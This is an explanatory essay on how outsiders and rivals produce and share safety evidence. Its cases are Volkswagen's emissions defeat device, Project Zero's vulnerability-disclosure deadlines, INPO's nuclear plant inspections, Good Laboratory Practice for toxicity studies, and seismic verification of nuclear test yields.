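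Two of the three cars were Volkswagens. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxide and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Routine government testing had not revealed a problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in the cars detected when they were being tested and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test.

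The ICCT published the results in 2014 and told both the California regulator and the EPA. It says it also alerted Volkswagen to a possible problem, so the company had heard about it by the middle of 2014. Whoever had written or approved the software already knew what it did and did not need persuading. Whether senior managers knew is a separate question, but the company as a whole did not lack evidence.

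Volkswagen at first appeared to accept the findings. It announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia researchers. But it blamed the high readings on technical faults and unusual driving conditions. California's engineers then tested recalled cars and found their emissions still too high. The two regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models for sale until the company explained the readings. On 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to the Californians that the cars contained a "defeat device", the legal term for such software. The EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September, and the chief executive resigned within days. Volkswagen faced a recall of 11 million cars worldwide, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*.

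In Volkswagen's case, the regulators' power to compel the company to act made the difference. Few laboratories had the equipment to repeat the test, and drivers could not see or feel the pollution, so buyers were unlikely to notice. On-road readings also vary with hills, temperature and driving style, so Volkswagen could blame the results on those conditions. The regulators had not known where to look until the researchers gave them evidence, but they had the power, which the researchers lacked, to demand an explanation and keep the next year's cars off the market.

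### From quarrels over publication to paid reports

Software makers hear about faults from outsiders far more often than carmakers do. Anyone with a copy of a program can look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an intruder do something the maker did not intend, such as read another user's files. For years, the people who found vulnerabilities and the makers argued over who should decide when to tell the public.

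Supporters of "full disclosure" published everything at once because they thought makers would otherwise ignore them and customers deserved a chance to protect themselves. Makers preferred "responsible disclosure", in which the finder told them privately and waited for a fix. The name annoyed people who did not think publishing was irresponsible. In 2010 Microsoft proposed calling its approach "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" instead, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* urged both sides to keep talking even when they disagreed. Coordinated disclosure now usually means telling a maker privately and publishing after an agreed or announced period, although Microsoft's version sets no deadline.

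The makers' preferred rules rested partly on their bargaining power. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) argues that a decade earlier Microsoft employed the largest share of security experts, directly or through consultancies. Firms that wanted its business had a reason to avoid employing its critics, even if Microsoft never asked them to. Errata Security is itself a critic, and this is an insider's account rather than a study. If accurate, it would help explain why finders with independent income had more freedom to set terms.

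Software makers also began to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its browser in 1995, and Microsoft started its own reward programme in 2013. Under such a "bug bounty", the maker pays the finder if it can confirm the flaw. A finder who wants the money therefore needs to report a flaw that the maker can reproduce on its own machines, rather than tell the alarming story that would attract the most attention. The two sides' interests still conflict, because the maker decides how much a flaw is worth and may require silence in return.

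Regular vulnerability reports also gave software makers a reason to build routines for handling them. A large software company has an address for reports, staff who reproduce and rank them, and scheduled dates for releasing fixes. A new report therefore enters a process that already has staff and a budget. Similarly, American cities mostly kept the tested messages that fitted something they were already doing.

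### Google's team for finding flaws in everyone's software

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the products of Apple, Microsoft and other competitors. Its researchers send the maker a detailed technical description with a deadline attached. Google Project Zero (2019), in a policy statement that the team has since updated, sets out the terms:

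- The maker has 90 days to release a fix. If it does so, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have time to install it.
- If a fix is not ready after 90 days but the maker commits to releasing it within another 14, Project Zero may wait.
- Otherwise it publishes on day 90, whether or not users have any protection.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days.

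In July 2025 Project Zero added an experiment (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would publicly name the maker, the product and the deadline, without describing the flaw. Many products contain components made by other companies, and the team hoped that firms using a flawed component would prepare to pass on the fix.

Google gains if customers lose confidence in its competitors, so other companies have a reason to suspect its Project Zero team. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) makes this point, but adds that half the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's own products. The reader considers equal treatment critical to the team's credibility. Project Zero says that its staff are normally the only people at Google who see a report about another company's product before publication. When it finds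 a flaw in a Google product, it uses the same reporting channels as an outside researcher.

Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, offers some evidence that the team treats Google and other companies equally. On 3 November 2026, it showed 44 open reports that were still within their deadlines, 33 of them about Apple software, and six that had passed 90 days without a fix. One of the six was Samsung's, and was only two days late. The other five concerned Google's Android system or its Pixel phones, and two of those dated from 17 March. A team that mainly wanted to make Google look good would be unlikely to publish this. The list also shows that a published deadline does not always produce a fix, even when the people who find a flaw and the people who must fix it work for the same company.

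### How often makers meet the deadline

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had recorded 2,131 reports with a 90-day deadline. Of these, 95 had become public before users could get a fix, so it puts its success rate at 95.5%. Since February 2015, when it introduced the 14-day extension, the rate has been 96.9%. Makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension.

These totals imply that makers fixed about 83% of the earlier flaws within the 90-day limit, compared with 85% of the later ones. Most of the apparent improvement after February 2015 therefore comes from giving makers two more weeks. The percentages leave out flaws that makers declined to fix, which made up about 4% of reports from 2019 to 2021.

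The average time to a fix is more informative. Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, gives the figures for flaws the team reported in those three years.

| Maker | Flaws fixed | Fixed within 90 days | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 25 |
| Oracle | 7 | 43% | 109 |
| All makers | 346 | 84% | 61 |

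The average time makers took to fix flaws reported by Project Zero fell from 67 days for those reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that researchers chose different targets each year, so the fall may partly reflect which products they examined. Makers may also handle Project Zero's reports faster than anyone else's because they trust the team and know it will publish, so the figures are weak evidence of how they would treat a report from an unknown student.

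Google made this comparison and does well in it, but the underlying records are public, and release schedules could explain the differences between makers. Schoen suspects that Microsoft is slow because it releases most security fixes once a month. Among web browsers, Google's Chrome took an average of 30 days to release a fix after a report, and Apple's WebKit took 73. Apple's engineers had a fix in the public code after about 12 days, so most of the delay came from waiting for the next release.

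### Microsoft's objection

On 11 January 2015, Google's Project Zero published a flaw in how Windows handles user profiles and sample code for exploiting it. Naked Security (2015) reports that Microsoft planned to release a fix on 13 January and had asked Google to wait.

Microsoft did not deny the flaw, but in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Chris Betz of its security response centre complained that the decision to publish it felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'", and that customers might suffer. He also objected to a company looking for flaws in competitors' products, pressing the competitors to fix them by a deadline and then publishing details that criminals could use. He argued that some fixes are more complex than others, and that updating an online service is different from repairing a decade-old platform on which tens of thousands of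 people have built applications.

Several critics thought Microsoft was protecting itself. Jericho (2015), in *Microsoft's latest plea for CVD is as much propaganda as sincere*, praised the improvement in the company's security work but regarded its appeal as partly propaganda. Errata Security accused Microsoft of having once forced a self-serving policy on everyone else. Neither criticism affects whether waiting two more days would have done any harm.

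Within five weeks Project Zero had introduced the 14-day extension. It said in its policy statement that it did so after "good feedback" from makers, and gave the example of a monthly update due two days after a deadline. Microsoft had a stake in the matter, but its point was sound, and Google acted on it while keeping deadlines. This was easier because the request was narrow. Google could offer the same fixed extension to every maker that had set a release date for its fix, without having to judge anyone's sincerity.

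In 2020 Project Zero also began to wait the full 90 days before disclosing flaws, even if a fix came out sooner, hoping that makers would do more thorough work, as Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90-day disclosure policy* reported. It introduced the present 30-day wait after a fix in 2021.

### Do deadlines put users in danger?

Microsoft argues against deadlines because criminals rarely exploit a flaw before a fix is available if the finder has told only the maker, and exploit published flaws more often. It says most customers cannot protect themselves without the maker's help, so early publication mainly helps attackers. A study of 473 exploited vulnerabilities supports part of this argument. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that criminals got a critical head start when working attack code appeared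 before a fix, and that early publication did not make companies fix the problem more urgently.

That study, by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, included only flaws that attackers had used, so it cannot show how often publication leads to an attack. Microsoft's comparison can make unpublished flaws look safer than they were, because victims may never find out that criminals exploited them.

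Project Zero replies that secrecy failed when Google tried it. For more than a decade before the team existed, Google's researchers let makers set the timetable for fixes. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. In that time attackers were finding some of the same flaws, although the team admits it cannot know how many. It also thinks publishing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers little help, because a typical report covers only one of several steps in an attack, and anyone able to supply the rest could probably find another flaw to use. It adds that makers usually release a fix soon after missing a deadline.

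The last claim does not always hold. The two Pixel flaws reported on 17 March 2026 were 141 days past their deadline on 3 November. The argument about incomplete attacks is stronger, but it would not apply to a flaw that gave an intruder full control by itself.

The two sides need to settle how much faster deadlines make companies work, because the case for deadlines depends heavily on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that deadlines bring every fix forward by 120 days, but 3 flaws in 100 become public 30 days before their fixes arrive. For every 100 flaws, deadlines then remove 12,090 days of secret exposure and add 90 days of public exposure. Users are better off unless a day of public exposure is more than about 130 times as dangerous as a secret one. If deadlines bring fixes forward by only 10 days, the break-even figure falls to about 12.

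### What the data say about patching speed

The economists Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang have tried, with colleagues, to measure this. In one study they used records from CERT, an American centre that passes vulnerability reports to software makers, and from the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that once an unfixed flaw became public, the chance of its maker releasing a fix on any given day rose to nearly two and a half times its previous level. For example, if a maker had a 1% chance each day of releasing a fix, half of its flaws would still be open after 69 days, compared with 27 days if the chance were 2.5%. Makers also fixed more severe flaws faster, and open-source makers were faster than others.

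Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied how pressure from other companies affects the fixing of security flaws. Different products sometimes contain the same flaw, for instance because their makers used the same code. The study estimated how the number of companies sharing a flaw affected the time each took to fix it. It found evidence of a direct effect from rivals in the same market and an indirect effect from companies in other markets that had the same flaw.

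One likely explanation for the indirect effect is that the first company to release a fix shows attackers where to look, which exposes the customers of every other company with the same flaw. Those companies then have to hurry, even if nobody has set them a deadline and the first company is in another market and can't take their customers.

Neither study assigned publication or competition at random. Flaws that became public early may have differed from the rest. If attackers were already using them, for example, makers would have hurried to fix them anyway. Both studies measure when the maker released a fix, while the Kenna and Cyentia study examined the security of companies' own networks. Makers may therefore respond to publication even if many of their customers do not. The two and a half times figure describes what happens after a flaw becomes public, whereas most of Project Zero's effect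 should come from the threat of publication. Google's record of slow fixes before it set deadlines is consistent with these estimates, but it is a before-and-after comparison by an interested party.

Deadlines probably help users on balance, because even a modest gain in speed applies to every flaw, while only a few flaws become public before they are fixed. The evidence is much weaker on whether 90 days is better than 60 or 120.

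### Apple's quarrel with Google over scale

In early 2019 a Google team found a small group of hacked websites that broke into visitors' iPhones and installed spying software. Another Google team, Project Zero, identified 14 vulnerabilities behind the attacks. On 1 February it reported the ones that were still unfixed to Apple, a competitor of Google, with a seven-day deadline. Apple released a fix six days later, on 7 February.

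The dispute began in August, when Beer (2019) of Project Zero published a long analysis. It estimated that the sites received thousands of visitors a week, and described a campaign "exploiting iPhones en masse" by people who had kept up the effort for at least two years. Apple's *A message about iOS security* (2019) replied that Google had created a false impression. Apple said the attack involved fewer than a dozen websites with content related to the Uighur community, and that the sites had operated for roughly two months. It also said that it already knew about the flaws when Google approached it, and had fixed them within ten days of learning of them. That fits the dates, since ten days before the 7 February fix was 28 January. iMore's *Apple responds vehemently to concerns about iOS security vulnerabilities* reported that Google said it stood by its research.

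The two companies may have been measuring different things. Beer inferred two years from the attack code, which included separate methods for almost every version of the iPhone's software from iOS 10 to iOS 12. That is good evidence that somebody had been developing attacks for a long time. Apple's figure of two months referred to how long the websites had been active. Both could be right, but an estimate of how many people the attackers reached would depend heavily on which period it used.

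"En masse" was also open to interpretation. The sites attacked every iPhone that visited rather than picking out individuals, but their visitors came mainly from one ethnic minority. TechCentral.ie's *Apple responds to Google security vulnerabilities report* (2019) notes that the sites also tried to exploit Google's own Android system, which Beer's post did not mention. It isn't clear whether Beer knew this at the time, but readers of the post could easily have concluded that only iPhone users were at risk.

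### Why a working demonstration is hard to dispute

Apple disputed almost everything Google said about the flaws except that they existed. Google had sent it the complete details, so Apple's engineers could watch the attack work on their own phones. Someone who dislikes Apple could falsely claim that a phone has a flaw, but an attack using that flaw would almost certainly fail on a phone without it. A working demonstration therefore carries almost the same weight whoever supplies it.

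A company can dispute a claim about risk on many more grounds than a test like the one *Teknikens Värld* ran with one car on a stretch of tarmac. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 ordinary compact cars rolls over each year while swerving, and that the fault in the A-Class tripled the rate. The 2,600 cars on the road in November 1997 would then have had fewer than one such accident a year on average, with a 46% chance of none. The fault would not have shown up in accident records for years, and Mercedes could have blamed any early crash on bad driving. A critic with only those records would have had to defend the sample, the comparison group and the adjustment for how people drove.

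A demonstration shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use, and the person giving it chooses the conditions. One tester told Automotive News Europe that the A-Class handled worse than the four other cars he tried, but that it began to tip for him only in an extreme slalom. A carmaker can fairly ask whether anyone would drive like that. Project Zero's sample code has the same limitation, since it usually proves one step of an attack but doesn't show whether a criminal could complete the rest.

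Project Zero says that it and makers rarely disagree about how serious a flaw is. When a maker decides a flaw is not worth fixing, Project Zero publishes the technical details with its own assessment of the maker's reasons. It then treats the flaw as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss, so a maker that has misjudged the danger has to defend its decision to people who can run the code themselves.

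## How have rivals arranged to rely on each other's safety evidence?

Project Zero sets its deadlines without asking the companies whose software it tests. Other rivals have agreed in advance who will run the tests, how, and who will see the results. American electricity companies began doing this for nuclear power stations in 1979, and governments did it for chemicals from 1981. The United States and the Soviet Union did it for underground nuclear explosions in 1988, after the American government had for years accused the Soviets of breaking a limit that they were probably keeping.

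### Power companies that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, because a plant can meet every government requirement and still be unsafe. That December the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The companies also hoped to avoid stricter regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to StoneTurn (2011), a review of health and safety regulation in the industry.

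The companies had unusually good reasons to worry about one another's plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes an industry in which everyone's future depended on the worst-run reactor, because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against them all. US law also requires every reactor's owner to contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. Most of the companies sold electricity in separate territories, so a neighbour's accident would not have brought them any customers, which made them easier to organise than carmakers or software companies would be.

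INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other power companies. The team spends about two weeks watching people work and looking at equipment, then presents its findings to the company's chief executive and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO also circulates reports of incidents, so that operators can learn from mistakes at other plants. Its board comes from the industry but rarely overrules the staff, according to StoneTurn, whose account of INPO's first 15 years relies mainly on Rees. INPO cannot fine anyone, but it announces the best and worst performers at an annual meeting of chief executives, a practice StoneTurn calls "management by embarrassment".

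A plant manager can't easily dismiss a visiting engineer as ignorant or hostile if the engineer runs a similar plant. But the people the engineer inspects may inspect his plant next year, which gives him a reason to be lenient. Peer review in other fields has sometimes failed because of this.

INPO does not publish its plant reports because, it argues, plant staff speak more freely to its inspectors in private. NRC officials may read the reports to check whether the NRC has missed anything. A group founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader spent nine years trying to obtain reports that INPO had given to the NRC. A federal appeals court ruled against the group in 1992, partly because companies might stop volunteering such information if the government could release it, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993. For his book, Rees interviewed more than a hundred people and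 obtained INPO documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which has to answer freedom-of-information requests because it is a federally owned power company.

Some people in the industry wanted less secrecy. In 1985 a panel of industry leaders recommended naming the plants that did best and those that needed special attention. According to StoneTurn, this was the only one of the panel's recommendations that the industry rejected. The National Research Council went further in 1992, proposing that persistently poor performers be publicly identified and threatened with losing their insurance.

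### Warnings about Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, largely failed to heed INPO's warnings for more than two years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board in January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC and accepted that management's response had been inadequate.

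In December 1984 an INPO team found that the plant's performance was declining. A year later another team listed 431 shortcomings, 141 of them in how people did their jobs, and gave the plant a 5. INPO had evaluated 44 plants since its previous visit and had given only three others a 5.

The company's managers came to the January 1986 meeting about these findings ready to argue. They successfully challenged four or five items, about 1% of the list, and much of the discussion then focused on those. A few days later, Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that even if a fifth of the findings were wrong, Peach Bottom would still have significantly more problems than most plants. He thought the managers were using their expertise to persuade Everett that all was well.

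Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting. The managers had questioned debatable findings to help INPO improve its inspections, he wrote, and the company fully accepted that Peach Bottom needed significant improvement. It had already drafted an improvement programme, and INPO found some progress when it returned in April. But INPO also wrote in its notes from that visit that a technical adviser had kicked a control-room operator behind the knee while the operator was running a reactor. Supervisors who saw this said nothing. In March the plant's operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. Similar mistakes had happened earlier at other plants, and the company had not trained its operators to avoid them.

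The regulator, the NRC, did no better at first. In June 1986 it imposed a $200,000 penalty for operator errors and complained that the operators were complacent. Its chairman met Everett privately in November to express concern. That autumn INPO inspected the plant again and improved its rating from 5 to 4.

Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers complained to managers about the operators' conduct, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) says that the agency learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty. On 31 March the NRC ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours.

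INPO had been warning the company for 27 months by then but had not discovered that operators were sleeping. People the company interviewed later described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, as well as video games and rubber-band fights. Inspectors who come on an expected date will rarely find anyone asleep. The engineers who reported the operators had been there on every shift, like the embedded evaluators that some people now propose for AI companies.

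The company then blamed the operators, while INPO blamed head office. In September 1987 Austin, who was also chief operating officer, told Pate that outside consultants had found that the problems were confined to the plant. The next day the head of the consultancy told Pate that the problems began at head office, and that he had clearly said so to the company weeks earlier. Pate took the episode as another sign that senior managers could not face criticism of themselves, though he did not accuse either man of dishonesty.

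In a letter of January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and said that nobody at head office had been held to account. He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, records that Austin resigned on 3 February and that Everett retired in April. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reports that the NRC's chairman had blamed sloppy management the previous September and told the executives that they would not restart the plant soon.

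In August 1988 the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million, the largest penalty in its history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. It also proposed fines for 33 current and former operators. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) faulted corporate as well as plant managers for failing to identify and correct the problem. The commission let the plant restart in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the commission's staff thought by then the company had dealt with the root causes.

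INPO had correctly identified a badly managed plant, but the company acted decisively only after the regulator had closed it. Pressure from the insurer or the company's board might have worked sooner. Since November 1984 the company had authorised INPO to send its evaluation reports to the insurer, as a condition of cover, but Pate's chronology mentions no action by the insurer before the shutdown. It also does not show INPO taking its case to the board until August 1987, when a board committee asked for a briefing.

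Confidentiality seems to have achieved little at Peach Bottom. The managers were defensive even in private, and in December 1987 they at first refused to let INPO read their internal investigation. If the rating of 5 had been published, the co-owners and the state government would have learned about the problem in early 1986. But the managers, who disputed five findings in private, might have disputed many more in public, and better-run companies might have become less open with INPO.

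Across the whole industry, INPO's record looks much better. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought INPO had been central to making nuclear power safer, and proposed it as a model for offshore drilling. A typical American reactor had several emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, but only about one every three years when StoneTurn wrote. However, the NRC had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and since all the companies belonged to INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members to isolate INPO's effect.

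*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group POGO, argues that the NRC gave way to the industry too readily. It quotes an agency official who complained in 1987 that the NRC had in effect left companies to regulate themselves. But the NRC closed Peach Bottom that same year. If the agency really had withdrawn, INPO would have had much less to threaten a stubborn company with.

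### Invented rats and a standard for records

A company that wants to sell a drug or pesticide has to give regulators toxicity studies, and it often pays a commercial laboratory to do them. In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test, near Chicago, was one of the largest such laboratories in the United States. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), grew suspicious of one of its rat studies, and inspectors visited the laboratory to investigate.

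They found that the laboratory had invented results and replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. Its notes used the abbreviation "TBD" for animals whose bodies were too badly decomposed to examine. American and Canadian regulators then went through hundreds of its studies and found most of those they audited invalid. In 1983 a jury convicted three of its former managers of fraud.

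Regulators had trusted these studies because the reports looked sound. An expert can spot a weak method in a report but can't tell from it whether the rats it describes existed. The FDA responded with a set of rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which it made final in 1978. A laboratory must write down its plan before a study begins and name one scientist responsible for the whole study. Staff must keep the raw data, and anyone who corrects a figure must leave the original legible and sign and date the change. A separate quality-assurance unit checks the work, and government inspectors can later compare the report with the records.

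### Accepting another country's data

In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. When a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's test methods and Good Laboratory Practice, regulators in the other member countries must accept its data, so companies don't have to repeat the same toxicity studies for each market.

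Regulators that rely on each other's safety studies can still draw their own conclusions. A Japanese regulator who receives a German study of a chemical can't insist that the company repeat the study in Japan, but can decide that the results justify a ban there even if Germany allows the chemical.

Each government inspects the laboratories in its own country, and inspectors from other countries periodically evaluate how well it does so. Regulators in Japan therefore don't need to know anything about a particular German laboratory if they trust the German inspectors. A laboratory that fails its inspections may have its studies rejected at home and abroad. If a government inspects badly, all the laboratories in its country could lose foreign business, so even honest laboratories have a reason to want strict inspections.

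Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997. While they set up their own inspections, they must accept members' data, but members do not yet have to accept theirs. By the early 2020s the system covered the OECD's 38 members and seven other countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. In 2019 the OECD estimated that its work on chemicals saved governments and companies more than €309 million a year, mainly because companies did not have to repeat tests.

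That estimate comes from the organisation that runs the system, and it depends on how many tests countries would otherwise have demanded. More importantly, it measures the savings from not repeating each other's studies, which would be the same even if those studies missed real dangers.

Critics of Good Laboratory Practice say it guarantees that an experiment was recorded honestly, but not that it was worth doing. The drug trials in which sponsors gave a competitor's product at an unhelpful dose, for example, could have had perfect records. The OECD's test methods do specify details such as the number of animals and the length of the study, but governments can take years to agree on a new method, so the approved ones tend to lag behind research.

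The dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and food-can linings, shows how a regulator may treat other evidence. In 2008 the FDA judged the chemical safe at the levels found in food, relying mainly on two industry-funded studies done under Good Laboratory Practice. Many university laboratories had reported effects at much lower doses. The following year the biologist John Peterson Myers and a large group of colleagues objected that the agency had treated good record-keeping as good science. They argued that one of the industry studies used a strain of rat that responds only weakly to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates.

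No rule prevents a regulator from using a university's study. But few university laboratories can afford a quality-assurance unit, and researchers often use new methods to look for effects that the approved ones might miss. A regulator who prioritises studies with full records will therefore tend to prioritise industry studies. The regulator's caution is understandable, because many academic studies are small and few university laboratories keep records that would let an inspector reconstruct an experiment.

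American agencies later tried to combine the two approaches. A government laboratory ran a large study of bisphenol A under Good Laboratory Practice and sent animals and tissue from it to university researchers, who examined them with their own methods. This settled whether the animals existed and what dose they had received, but in 2018 the two groups still disagreed about what the results meant. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its safe daily intake for the chemical by a factor of 20,000, largely because of university research on immune cells in mice, though this research took a long time to change the limit.

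### Why one tremor gave two answers

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side planned to check on the other with seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground. Such large explosions are easy to detect from another continent, but seismologists have to work out their power, or yield, from the strength of the vibrations.

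They first calculate a magnitude from the waves that arrive earliest. They then convert it into a yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constants depend on the rock beneath the test site. The upper mantle under Nevada, where the United States tested, is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The waves pass more easily through the mantle under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there. Published constants for the two sites give very different yields for a magnitude of 6.0.

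| Site | A | B | Calculation | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | (6.0 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.57 | about 370 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | (6.0 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.07 | about 117 kilotons |

The last step raises 10 to the power of the number in the fourth column. An American analyst who used the Nevada formula would mistake a Soviet test well within the limit for one more than twice the legal size.

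American scientists had known about this problem since the 1960s. Van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, and that the Nevada formula estimated its yield at 300 kilotons. In 1977 a US Air Force scientific panel agreed to correct for the difference between the American and Soviet sites, but it chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests.

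With the published constants, the full correction at 150 kilotons is about 0.4 magnitude units. Subtracting only 0.2 from the magnitude of 6.0 and applying the Nevada formula gives 209 kilotons, which is still above the limit. The US government's constants were secret, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a cautious adjustment could make legal tests look like violations.

Deliberately erring towards false alarms can be sensible if readers of the results allow for it. From 1981 to 1990, however, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes estimated that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons, whereas those who believed the Soviets were cheating claimed 260 to 800, according to the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*.

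Officials also misused the uncertainty in the measurements. When seismologists said that an estimate might be wrong by a factor of two, they meant that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But the chance of a 300-kiloton test being measured at 150 or below was less than one in 40.

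A government that wanted to cheat could not rely on measurement error to hide its violations. A 200-kiloton test would appear to be below the limit about 21% of the time. If the errors were independent, five such tests in a row would all appear to be below it only about once in 2,500 attempts.

Van der Vink and Paine think that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one, and point out that the agencies judging whether a treaty could be verified opposed further limits on testing. They were not neutral either, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that wanted to show that verification was possible. But the arithmetic does not depend on anyone's motives, and in 1990 the US government dropped the phrase "likely violation".

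### Instruments on the other side's territory

In May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences made an agreement, and their scientists set up three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakhstan test site. The Soviet Union suspended its tests from August 1985 to February 1987, so at first the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record.

The project mattered mainly because it showed that the Soviets would allow foreign instruments near a nuclear test site. American officials had complained that they lacked data from inside the Soviet Union. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 government stations there, and the Soviets seemed willing, but the White House refused. In 1988 a group of American universities and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy on a larger joint programme, with about 20 stations planned in the region. The Soviets received data from American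 stations in return.

The Reagan administration preferred to measure explosions on site. Its method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration said the yield estimates would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But the method requires long preparation at a known site, so it would be useless against a secret test. An error of one metre in the cable's distance from the bomb can also change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

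In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the American and Soviet governments each measured an explosion at the other's test site. Soviet scientists observed the American test in Nevada. CORRTEX, the American measurement method, reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismometers had measured 140, as planned. Both sides could have reported their measurements honestly, because 163 is well within a factor of 1.3 of 140. But by the standard that American officials had applied to Soviet tests, the American test might have counted as a likely violation.

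*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) calculates from seismic waves that the Soviet explosion on 14 September had a yield of 113 kilotons. Measuring an explosion on site gives seismologists a reference point for the formula they use to calculate yields there, so they no longer have to guess how the geology differs from Nevada's. The Soviets also gave the Americans the yields of five earlier tests. The two governments agreed detailed verification rules, and in September 1990 the US Senate unanimously approved the treaty. Relations between the two countries had improved greatly by then, so this progress can't be credited entirely to better measurements.

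The American government refused to publish the Soviet yields, even though, according to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviets had given permission. Outsiders had to rely on a list of yields in a Soviet journal. The list could have been false, but other countries already had recordings of the explosions, and invented yields would have been unlikely to match them. Ringdal (1989) compared Soviet figures with recordings made in Norway and found that one type of wave could give very accurate yield estimates. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) also found a remarkably good fit with yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

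The old argument over yields returned when India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and there was no joint measurement to settle it. American seismologists used the Semipalatinsk formula and estimated the main explosion at only 12 kilotons. *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions* (2009) argues that the formula does not suit the granite at India's site, and that the seismic waves fit a yield of about 60 kilotons.

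### Where the three arrangements differ

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Nuclear test limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | INPO's staff and engineers from other companies | Laboratories, usually paid by the manufacturer | Each government, using its own instruments |
| Who sees the results | The company, with access for the NRC and the insurer | Regulators wherever the company seeks approval | Both governments, and the public only in part |
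| What happens to a member that ignores the arrangement | Embarrassment before other executives, then complaints to its board and regulator | Other countries may refuse its laboratories' data | A public accusation and possibly the end of the treaty |
| Evidence that it worked | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, but no comparison group | Less duplicated testing | Yields that agreed with independent recordings |

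Each group chose its methods before it knew whom a result would favour. This avoided the kind of quarrel that followed the 1977 correction, when a technical choice about geology determined whether a government had broken its word. Members also kept the right to draw their own conclusions. A regulator that had to ban whatever another country banned would have had much more reason to dispute that country's data.

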